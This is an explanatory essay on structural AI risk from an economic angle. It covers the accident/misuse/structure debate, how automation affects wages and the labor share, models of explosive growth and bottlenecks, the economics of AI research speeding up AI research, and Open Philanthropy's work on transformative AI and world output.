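# Economists and the structural view of AI risk: growth, wages, market power and political leverage

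## What "structural" AI risk means, and the economics it rests on

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, competition or the distribution of power, rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user. The idea belongs to AI governance, the study of the institutions under which people build and use AI. Its economic version concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In this version, machines take over more and more of the work, output grows faster, human labor loses its market value, the owners of AI collect the income, and citizens lose the influence that came from employers and states needing their work. This could happen even if everyone involved were competent and well-meaning and every AI system did what its developers wanted.

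### Accident, misuse and structure

Researchers used to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine-learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. Misuse is when people use AI for harmful ends, such as faking video for political disruption. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called this division the prevailing approach in the field and argued that it misses a great deal.

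Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels focus on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Remedies then target the same step, by deterring bad users or making engineers more careful. Their counterexample was the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent but still debated reading, Europe's railroads contributed to the war because their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilize fast and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the railroads, and the trains worked as intended. In many such situations, the risk would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

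They applied this perspective to AI in two directions. One is that AI can change the environment in which people act. Their main case was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after a first blow. If AI helps states track hidden missiles and submarines, that ability becomes less secure, and even a defensively minded government comes under pressure to escalate early in a crisis. The war that followed might not involve any AI system. They made a similar point about cyber conflict. If AI strengthens attackers more than defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks in advance.

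The environment also influences AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car was in a fatal crash, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Different incentives would have helped, and better engineering might have too.

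### How much economics was there from the start

In one sentence of their 2019 article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that researchers had linked AI to monopolistic markets (if AI brings increasing returns to scale and so favors big companies), to labor displacement (if it makes substituting capital for labor more attractive) and to the erosion of privacy. They did not develop any of these links. They also remarked that social scientists had been slow to pay attention to AI, with some exceptions, "especially within economics". One exception was Furman and Seamans (2018). *AI and the Economy* reviewed the evidence and concluded that AI and robotics could raise productivity growth but might have mixed effects on labor, particularly in the short run.

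Dafoe had given the subject more room in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda for the new field. Its list of risks opens with labor displacement, inequality and an oligopolistic global market, meaning one that a few firms dominate. He argued that digital products favor winner-take-all markets because they cost almost nothing to copy, and that AI widens the range of products firms can digitize. Workers' share of national income was already falling, and he expected it to keep shrinking with human-level AI. Inequality would then rise, because capital is distributed less equally than the ability to work. If countries taxed profitable AI companies to pay for redistribution and retraining, AI capital might leave, leading to a race to the bottom on tax. For the economics he cited Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on income distribution, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones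 on growth.

Dafoe also did not think the danger depended on far more capable systems. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said that mass labor displacement and oligopoly could emerge even if AI technology stopped where it was in 2018 and people only added data, sensors and computing capacity.

Still, the agenda gives these economic worries less weight than their place at the head of the list suggests, though it supports them with good references. Dafoe named four sources of catastrophic risk: robust totalitarianism, great-power war, superhuman AI whose aims do not fully match human values, and a slow erosion of values as competitors give up what they care about to keep up. Lost wages and concentrated markets are not among them. He put the distribution of control over economic assets first among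 the factors that shape whether a government is liberal and democratic, yet his subsection on inequality and government is two sentences long and essentially advises reviewing the existing literature. He also thought research on the international economy was most relevant while AI gave no strategic military benefit, because security concerns would likely dominate once it did. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe explained in 2019 how AI could change the environment in which people act, they developed examples from nuclear and cyber conflict. They did discuss market pressure in their account of the Uber crash, but to explain a lapse in safety rather than any effect on wages or incomes.

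### The dispute over the categories

Krueger (2023), a machine-learning researcher, criticized the older two-way division on different grounds in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction). He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He argued that calling a disaster an accident absolves developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that somebody set out to cause it, but in his view almost nobody wants to destroy the world; most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everybody in exchange for a large personal benefit. He later added that he objected mainly to using the two words as a dichotomy.

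Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" does assign blame when a company deploys a product (people blame Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX), whereas "structural" sounds as if no person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. He worried that the word "accident" would lead people to think developers need only be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them toward less caution. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep the distinction between AI that does what its designers intended and AI that does what they never wanted, but he agreed that some cases are neither accident nor misuse, such as a war in which both sides use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the work people do, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Another commenter, zeshen, defended the categories as practical, comparing them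 to gun deaths, where safety protocols, legislation and better international relations address different kinds of death.

The more useful clarification had come a year earlier, when Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, proposed treating structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. The structural factors in a risk are the incentives that make people, even competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do something harmful. On this view, the Uber crash was partly an accident and also had structural causes. It makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural; one can only ask how much incentives matter to a given risk. In the comments on the post, Clarke said more loosely that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often a complicated mixture of all three, and that one could label each risk by whichever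 it "mostly" is, except that nobody knows quite what "mostly" means. Another comment noted that the law has several grades between intent and accident: a known side effect, a known chance of one, and a chance that the person should have known about.

Later definitions remain blurry. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divided structural risks into those that begin with social structures, those that begin with AI systems, and harmful feedback loops between the two, and argued that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He may well be right, but the label then does little to distinguish one AI risk from another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term "systemic" for risks that include the concentration of power, and predicts that most real cases will combine several categories.

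*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, gives the most precise test for structural risk. It counts a harm as structural if it arises among several people, organizations or AI systems and if nobody could have prevented it simply by changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The paper sets such risks aside because each often needs its own remedy, and those remedies often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

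The economic argument meets this test more clearly than most. A firm that refuses to replace its workers loses customers to rivals that do replace theirs, and wages fall anyway. Clarke and Whittlestone also counted monopolistic markets among the cases that need neither malice nor incompetence. So whether the economics is right matters more here than the dispute over borderline cases.

### Production, wages and the labor share

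In slides for a talk to machine-learning researchers, Dafoe wrote that mass labor displacement would follow "if AI substitutes, rather than complements, labor". Economists can state that condition exactly with a few standard definitions.

A production function is a rule that gives an economy's output $Y$ for each combination of inputs, or factors of production. The simplest version has two inputs: labor $L$ and capital $K$, which here includes machines, buildings and compute, the computing capacity on which AI systems run. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. In a competitive market, the wage $w$ equals the marginal product of labor, because rivals would outbid a firm that paid less, and a firm that paid more could raise its profit by employing fewer workers. The labor share, $wL/Y$, is the fraction of national income that workers receive.

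Take $Y = K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$, a form that economists use often. The marginal product of labor is

$$w = 0.6\,(K/L)^{0.4}.$$

If capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same, the wage rises by a factor of $2^{0.4}$, or about 32%, because workers have more equipment and each hour of their time becomes more valuable. Output also rises by 32%, so the labor share stays at 60% however much capital the economy accumulates.

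Now suppose $Y = K + L$, so that a unit of capital does exactly what a worker does. One more worker adds one unit of output whatever the amount of capital, so the wage is always 1. If capital grows from $K = L$ to $K = 99L$ while the number of workers stays fixed, output grows fiftyfold and workers' share of income falls from half to 1%. The whole gain goes to the owners of capital. Workers earn as much as before, but they are much poorer relative to those owners.

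The two economies differ in their elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. The elasticity is 1 in the first economy and infinite in the second. As capital accumulates, the labor share falls if the elasticity is above 1 and rises if it is below 1. The table compares three economies in which capital grows from $L$ to $99L$ with the number of workers fixed.

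| Elasticity | Production function | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$ | 6.3 times higher | 6.3 times higher | stays at 60% |
| 2 | $(0.5K^{0.5}+0.5L^{0.5})^2$ | 30 times higher | 5.5 times higher | 50% to 9% |
| Infinite | $K + L$ | 50 times higher | unchanged | 50% to 1% |

In the middle row, the labor share collapses while the wage rises more than fivefold. A falling labor share is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that workers are getting poorer. People often get this wrong when they argue about AI and wages.

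### Automation task by task

The task model represents automation as moving particular pieces of work from people to machines, which a single number for the whole economy can't show. Output requires many tasks, and for each task firms use people or machines, whichever costs less. Suppose all tasks are equally important, total spending divides evenly among them, and a person and a machine are equally good at any task both can do. If machines can do 40% of the tasks, and do them more cheaply than people, the economy behaves like the first example, with an exponent of 0.4 on capital and a labor share of 60%. If progress in AI lets machines do 50%, the exponent rises to 0.5 and the labor share drops to 50%.

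This step can raise or lower the wage. With two units of capital per worker, it raises output by 9% and lowers the wage by 9%. With ten units per worker, it raises output by 28% and the wage by 7%. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which pushes the wage down, but cheaper production of everything else makes those tasks more valuable, which pushes it up. The cost saving is larger when capital is plentiful.

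That balance ends when machines can do every task. Output becomes $K + L$, and a person earns what a machine earns for the same work, which is why economists discuss wages falling to the cost of compute. With ten units of capital per worker, going from half the tasks to all of them raises output by about 74% and cuts the wage by about two-thirds. But if production requires a task that only people can do, that task becomes a bottleneck, and its price rises sharply as everything else gets cheaper.

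Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep an input in use. Suppose an hour of a person's work costs 20 dollars and an AI system can do the same work for 1 dollar. If one company controls the only such system, it can charge just under 20 dollars and keep almost 19 as rent. If many companies sell equivalent systems, competition pushes the price toward 1 dollar and customers keep the difference. The ordinary return on capital in the $K + L$ economy is not rent in this sense, so income can shift away from workers even without monopoly, but market power determines how few people receive it.

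### From growth to leverage

These pieces fit together into a causal chain of four steps.

1. Growth. In the economy $K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$, each doubling of capital per worker cuts the return on capital by about a third, so investment slows itself down. In the economy $K + L$ the return never falls, and owners can keep reinvesting. As Shah and colleagues sum up the literature, a broad range of economic models predict explosive growth, roughly ten times the usual rate, if AI enables capital to substitute for labor.

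2. Wages. The same substitution that keeps the return on capital high removes the reason for wages to rise with output. If machines come to do all tasks and their cost keeps falling, the wage falls with it.

3. Rents. Income goes to whoever owns the machines, and more narrowly to a few firms if they have market power over AI. This step need not wait for the growth. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, who sees competition policy as a critical tool, warns that without suitable measures there may be no AI-driven take-off and the resulting inequality would still dwarf anything experienced to date.

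4. Leverage. Bargaining power is the ability to get concessions because others need something you can withhold, and most people have their labor, their taxes and their military service. Dafoe saw the military part of this in 2018, when he wrote that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress a population without the consent of officers and soldiers, who have historically been one check on rulers. Extended to workers and taxpayers, the argument leads to what later writers call gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation step by step, without a sudden takeover.

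## How automation could speed up growth, and what slows it

The economic argument about structural risk begins with growth, since governments and workers have less time to adapt when an economy changes faster. Automation could speed up growth in two ways. Machines could replace workers in producing goods and services, so an economy could expand its workforce by building more machines. Machines could also replace researchers, so income from new ideas would fund more machines, which would find more ideas. Between 2015 and 2021, growth theorists worked out what each would require. They agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about how much bottleneck tasks would slow growth.

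### Replacing workers

Once machines can do every task, the return on capital no longer falls as capital accumulates. Output is then $Y = AK$, where $A$ is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. If owners invest a fraction $s$ of output and a fraction $\delta$ of capital wears out each year, output grows at the rate

$$g_Y = g_A + sA - \delta,$$

where $g_A$ is the rate at which machines improve. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call the result a "Type I" growth explosion. The growth rate rises without bound, because $A$ keeps rising, but it is finite at every date.

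How much automation speeds up growth depends on how fast machines improve. Suppose a dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, investment is 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If machines do everything but never get better, growth is 3.3% a year, which is unremarkable. If they improve by 2% a year, growth starts at 5.3% and takes about 70 years to reach 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth. If they improve by 10% a year, growth reaches 30% in about 11 years.

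The economist Robin Hanson built a model along these lines well before most growth theorists took an interest. He announced a first draft on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of futurists (Hanson 1998, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*). In the full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, output depends on labor, computers and all other capital. Labor can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to do a person's job. As long as such machines cost more than people, nobody builds them, and computers only help people work. Once they are cheap enough, firms build as many as they want, and the size of the workforce no longer depends on births.

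Hanson derived the growth rate as

$$g = \frac{g_A + \alpha g_H + \gamma p}{1-\beta-\gamma}.$$

Here $g_A$ is general technical progress, $g_H$ is population growth, and $p$ is the rate at which computer prices fall. The exponents $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure the importance of human labor, other capital and computers. He chose $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, with technical progress of 1% a year, population growth of 1.5%, and computer prices that halve every two years, so $p$ is about 35% a year, continuously compounded. These values give growth of 4.3% a year. When machines take over labor, labor's weight of 0.25 moves from $\alpha$ to $\gamma$, and the same formula gives 45%, so output doubles every 18 months. Most of the increase comes from raising the weight on falling computer prices from 0.02 to 0.27.

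Growth is slower if people keep some jobs, perhaps because customers value being served by a human. With an exponent of 0.05 on human labor, output takes 27 months to double, or about 31% growth a year. Hanson also tried letting technology improve with production experience. In that version, lowering the exponent on human labor from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible. A model this sensitive is a poor forecasting tool. Hanson preferred the version with constant rates of progress because it was more conservative.

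He had reason to call his estimates conservative, since he assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together. But some of his other assumptions were generous, including that capital never wears out and that investors can produce it instantly. To show that such growth was not absurd, he cited his own projection from the history of world output. It gave a median date of around 2025 for output to start doubling every one to two years, though he stressed the large uncertainty. No such shift had happened by 2026.

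In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021, first circulated in 2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus examined whether the economy had begun to approach a "singularity", a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply. In a typical simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital, such as computers, is 1.25. Capital's share of income rises slowly and growth accelerates, even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

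With an elasticity of 1.25, each 1% increase in effective capital per worker raises the ratio of capital income to labor income by only 0.2%. Technical improvement of 10% a year therefore raises the ratio by about 2% a year, and investment adds to that. The shift is easy to miss at first, so testing for it is useful.

Nordhaus listed six predictions about which way measurable quantities should move if the economy were on this path. Hanson reported in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*, that four of the six failed because the best estimates had the opposite sign. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His tests are good evidence against an acceleration already under way in the period he studied. They are weaker evidence about a threshold like the one in Hanson's simplest model, where growth stays at 4.3% until machines become cheap enough to replace people. An economist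 who ran the tests a year before that point would have found little sign of the coming change.

### Replacing researchers

Growth theorists usually treat technology as a stock of ideas $A$ that grows through research. A common form is

$$\dot{A} = R\,A^{\varphi},$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the flow of new ideas, $R$ is research effort, and $\varphi$ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If $\varphi$ is positive, old ideas help. If it is negative, the easy discoveries have already gone and each new one is harder. When people do the research and $\varphi$ is below 1, ideas can keep growing at a constant rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. With $\varphi = -2$, for example, a research workforce that grows 3% a year yields 1% a year of technical progress.

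In their model, Aghion and his co-authors replace researchers with capital. Ideas raise output, output funds more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. The economists show that output becomes infinite in a finite time if $\varphi$ is above zero, which they call a "Type II" explosion.

The reason is easier to see in a simplified version in which ideas alone determine the pace of research, so the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\varphi}$. If $\varphi = 0.5$ and growth starts at 2% a year, technology first doubles after 29 years, then after another 21, then after another 15. Each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit within 100 years. No real economy could reach infinite output, so the model must fail before then, but growth would be extreme long before it did.

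Machines need not do all the research for this to happen, if tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Let $\alpha$ now be the share of goods-producing tasks that machines do and $\beta$ the share of research tasks. When output is proportional to the stock of ideas, the condition for an explosion is

$$\varphi + \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} > 1.$$

The fraction measures the loop through the economy. Better ideas raise output and therefore capital, especially if machines already do much of the ordinary work, and the extra capital then does research. If machines do 40% of the ordinary work and $\varphi = 0$, they must do more than 60% of research to set off an explosion. If $\varphi = -2$, even complete automation of research is not enough unless machines also do more than two-thirds of the ordinary work. The last step of the proof printed in the chapter was wrong, but the economist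 Philip Trammell supplied a correct one, so the result stands.

The value of $\varphi$ therefore matters at least as much as how far machines have taken over research, which matters less by itself than many discussions of AI suggest. Aghion and colleagues noted that many growth models and the associated evidence suggest innovation is becoming harder, which fits a low $\varphi$. Part of the difficulty may be that human researchers need ever longer to learn what their predecessors knew, and an AI system that can absorb far more of the literature might avoid this problem. But if good ideas are running out, the AI system would face the same shortage as human researchers.

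They also considered an AI that improves only its own thinking and becomes superintelligent without help from the wider economy. Its direct effects on output would be modest if physical tasks remained essential. It could still cause a growth explosion by inventing better ways to do physical work, unless physical limits prevented this.

### Bottlenecks and cost disease

A simple calculation shows how much a bottleneck can hold back. Suppose output is the harmonic mean of two equally important tasks,

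$$Y = \frac{2}{1/x_1 + 1/x_2},$$

and both start at 1. If the amount of the first task rises a hundredfold, output rises to 1.98. If the first task becomes infinitely productive, output rises to 2, because the economy still has only one unit of the second. The harmonic mean is the case in which the elasticity of substitution is one-half. The table shows output under other elasticities, with the second task unchanged.

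| Elasticity between the tasks | First task up 10 times | Up 100 times | Up without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (harmonic mean) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If the people who did the first task move to the second, they double the amount of that work too, and output ends up four times as high instead of twice. This large gain happens only once, and afterward growth depends on getting better at the second task.

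The economist William Baumol described the historical version of this in 1967, and economists call it his "cost disease". As productivity grows quickly in industries such as farming and manufacturing, their products become cheaper, and a growing share of total spending goes to industries where productivity grows slowly, including many services. In the harmonic example, spending on the first task falls from half of the total to about 1% after it becomes a hundred times more productive, so further improvements in it hardly affect overall growth.

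Hanson's model belongs in the middle row of the table because he assumed that each type of job keeps a constant weight in output however cheap it becomes. Computer prices can then fall forever without their effect on growth weakening. With an elasticity below 1, that effect would fade unless machines took over the other jobs too. His 45% figure depends on this assumption about as much as on any of the numbers he listed.

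History gives some support to the cost disease. In the simplest automation model, by the economist Joseph Zeira, long-run growth equals technical progress divided by the share of tasks that people still do. If technical progress is 1.2% a year, automating 40% of tasks gives 2% growth, and 80% gives 6%. Yet people have been automating work for at least 200 years, and for most of the twentieth century both growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly stable in the United States. One explanation, from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. Another, from Aghion and colleagues, is that automation pushes capital's share up while the falling price of automated goods pulls it down.

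Their model can produce ordinary growth even as machines come close to doing every task. With an elasticity of one-half and machines taking over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output growth settles at 2%. If capital is worth three years of output, its share of income levels off at one-third. People still earn the other two-thirds while doing a fraction of the tasks that shrinks toward zero, because those tasks are essential and the whole workforce concentrates on them.

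This reassuring result holds only if automation does not go too fast. Restrepo pointed out that if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly relative to investment, capital's share of income goes to 100% and the economy behaves like $Y = AK$. The result also requires that some human task always remains, because the bottleneck would disappear if machines did every task.

Even if AI removed one bottleneck to growth, another might replace it. Computers have become about $10^{11}$ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face physical limits on converting heat into work. Aghion and colleagues pointed out that the gains in computing had not accelerated economic growth. They therefore expected growth to depend on "what is essential but hard to improve", and more intelligence might not change that. They also described how AI could weaken the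 incentive to innovate. Suppose each innovation needs a first step that machines can do and a second that requires people. If AI makes the first step nearly instantaneous, rivals replace each new product almost as soon as it appears. Nobody then earns enough from an invention to pay for the human part, and innovation tapers off.

### The case for small gains

The forecasts above concern machines that can do nearly everything. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would produce a total productivity gain of less than 1% within ten years. He started with the share of work that current AI could affect and kept only the part that firms would find profitable to automate within the decade. For that part, he took an average cost saving from experiments in which people used AI assistants. He then calculated the productivity gain using Hulten's theorem, under which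 a small saving in one activity raises the economy's productivity by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of output.

For example, if AI can affect 20% of work, firms automate a quarter of that, and costs fall by 15%, the gain is $0.20 \times 0.25 \times 0.15$, or 0.75%. None of these assumptions looks extreme, but the gain is small because it is the product of three fractions.

The objection is that this calculation assumes how much work AI will take over, which is the point in dispute. If AI could affect twice as much work, the gain would double. The formula also has no term for AI that speeds up research. Hulten's theorem works well only for small changes, because it uses today's spending shares. If AI improved some tasks a hundredfold, the true gain could be several times larger or smaller than those shares imply, depending on the elasticity, as the table above shows. The calculation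 is a sensible check on claims about AI that affects a limited share of work, but it cannot show whether that share will stay limited.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti modeled how automation of both goods and ideas spreads over time, and fitted their model to American economic history. In the model, growth accelerates only slowly because the tasks that people still do are weak links that limit output. This helps explain how someone could accept the whole argument for faster growth and still expect decades of nearly normal economic statistics.

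### When AI research speeds up AI research

Machines seem most likely to replace researchers first in AI development itself. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that it is handing a growing share of this work to its own AI systems. These systems cannot yet design a successor alone, and Anthropic does not regard that outcome as inevitable. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argued that this does not follow, because ideas may become harder to find and research may run into bottlenecks.

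They looked for the condition under which AI progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute. Their measure of technology is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level. The compute needed to match the training performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The condition is

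$$\varphi + a\,c > 1.$$

Here $\varphi$ means the same as before, $c$ is the percentage by which a 1% gain in efficiency raises AI capabilities, and $a$ is the percentage by which a 1% gain in capabilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. This condition has the same form as the one for the whole economy, but the loop now runs through AI capabilities instead of output and capital.

Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors put $\varphi$ well below 1, and studies of software and AI algorithms also find that ideas alone do not sustain an acceleration. Sustaining one would also require more capable AI to make AI research more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this feedback would be strong enough if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reported gains for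 engineers, they roughly estimated the actual figure at about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. The feedback therefore did not yet seem strong enough, but they found ample evidence that it had recently been getting stronger.

Uncertainty about the 15% threshold could close the gap between 9% and 15%. The threshold depends partly on the return to research, measured as the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves across all stages of model development range from about 3.5 to 10 times a year, and on a logarithmic scale the highest is nearly twice the lowest. If everything else stayed the same, moving from the lowest estimate to the highest would cut the required 15% nearly in half, to below 9%. In a 2026 research note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors called the calibration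 "very loose" and a first draft. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Much of the evidence that would settle the matter is private, including how much AI companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If even clever AI systems need that much compute to test their research ideas, experiments could become the bottleneck. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the co-authors, had earlier tried to measure how easily labor can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

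A bottleneck can also end an acceleration after it has started. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes whose compute use adds up, and AI is good at improving only one. Overall efficiency then behaves like the harmonic mean of the two processes' efficiencies, and progress stalls once the process that AI can improve uses almost no compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where people can check an answer easily, such as making a trained model run faster, and less where checking is harder, such as designing a new architecture. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a 2026 report for the research institute Epoch AI in which Trammell argued that limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay a singularity even after machines do all the research. Some experiments have to wait for the results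 of others, however many researchers there are.

Economic feedback can instead speed up growth, because more capable AI raises output and the extra output pays for more computing capacity. Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2021 report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), later worked with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek on a theory that connects this feedback with other kinds of progress. Cunningham and colleagues build on it in their own model, where growth also generates more data. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.6% and the growth of computing capacity by 0.5%, while a 1% increase in computing capacity speeds up its own growth by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. Neither would accelerate alone, since 0.6 is below 1. But if both rise by 1%, each one's progress speeds up by 1.1%, so together they accelerate. Automating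 AI research might therefore not be enough for acceleration by itself, but could be once sales pay for more computers. Within individual companies, revenue already pays for more chips, though this feedback may be slower than the feedback through software.

Faster AI research would still not guarantee faster economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise output. They say Trammell and Korinek largely set this distinction aside in their survey of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). An AI company might automate code optimization and accelerate rapidly by its own measures, while its systems improved much less at work whose quality is hard to check.

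Benjamin Jones reached a similar conclusion about research in general in his chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research's (NBER) 2025 conference on transformative AI. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarizes his view that physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt new products would limit innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. A system that is fairly good at most research tasks would then add more to innovation than one that is superhuman at a few. Even if an AI designs a drug in an afternoon, testing it in patients still takes years.

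## Open Philanthropy's research on explosive growth

Growth theorists had asked what AI would need to do to speed up growth. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, wanted to know how likely AI was to do so before 2100. The organization, which changed its name on November 18, 2025, says it began funding AI safety in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It chooses causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how much philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and how much additional funding would achieve. Its AI budget therefore depended partly on how large a change AI could bring.

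### Putting a number on "transformative"

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016), a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. In his more detailed definition, AI could qualify by doing everything human scientists do and so developing the technology behind such a transition. It could also qualify by doing, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, in 2016. A surveillance or weapons technology that drove the transition itself would count too. None of these requires a machine that resembles a human mind. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and said he would give the cause lower priority if he didn't believe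 this.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser writes that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, picturing something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

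Ajeya Cotra, another researcher there, expressed the definition as a growth rate in a draft report. Transformative AI would make world output grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times as fast as now, and she thought it about 50% likely by 2050 and 80% likely by 2100. Tom Davidson explained in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) why such high probabilities for an extraordinary event led Open Philanthropy to look to economics. If economists had strong reasons to expect growth of 3% a year until 2100, those would also be strong reasons to reject Cotra's forecast. Growth theory might have ruled out transformative AI this century, but it could not show that anybody would build it.

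### Roodman's 12,000 years of output

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) looks for a pattern in estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The early figures are rough. The estimate for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people times $400 a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. The figure for 2019 is $73.6 trillion.

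An economy that grows exponentially takes the same time over every doubling. World output has doubled faster as it has become larger, which makes its growth superexponential. Roodman found that a simple curve, a power law, follows the whole record closely. The values he gives for it correspond to roughly

$$Y(t) \approx \$500\text{ trillion} \times \left(\frac{10}{2047-t}\right)^{1.8},$$

where $t$ is the year. The formula gives about $1.4 billion for 10,000 BCE and $78 trillion for 2019. Its growth rate is $1.8/(2047-t)$, which is 0.5% a year in 1700 and 30% around 2041. In 2047 the denominator reaches zero and output becomes infinite.

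Roodman added random shocks to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, borrowing mathematics that economists use to price stock options. In the fitted model, the median date of infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side, and the probability that output never explodes is 1 in $10^{69}$. That probability is implausibly small because the calculation assumes that the equation itself is right. Roodman noted that his estimates leave out uncertainty about the model's structure.

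He then tested the model on history by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and in 1870 and 1913 it was also above the 90th. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks like a break with the earlier pattern. Since 1990, however, growth has been slower than the model predicts. The formula above implies growth of more than 6% in 2019, about twice the actual rate, so the world was already off the curve that leads to 2047.

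Roodman showed that the infinity also appears in standard growth models if people invest in technology as well as in workers, machines and skills, so it is not just an accident of curve-fitting. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output. If a generation's investment doubles all four, twice the workers, machines and skills produce twice as much, and better technology doubles output again, making it 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation raises each stock from 2 to 6, and output rises from 4 to 36. Another round brings output to 1,764, and each generation multiplies it by more than the one before.

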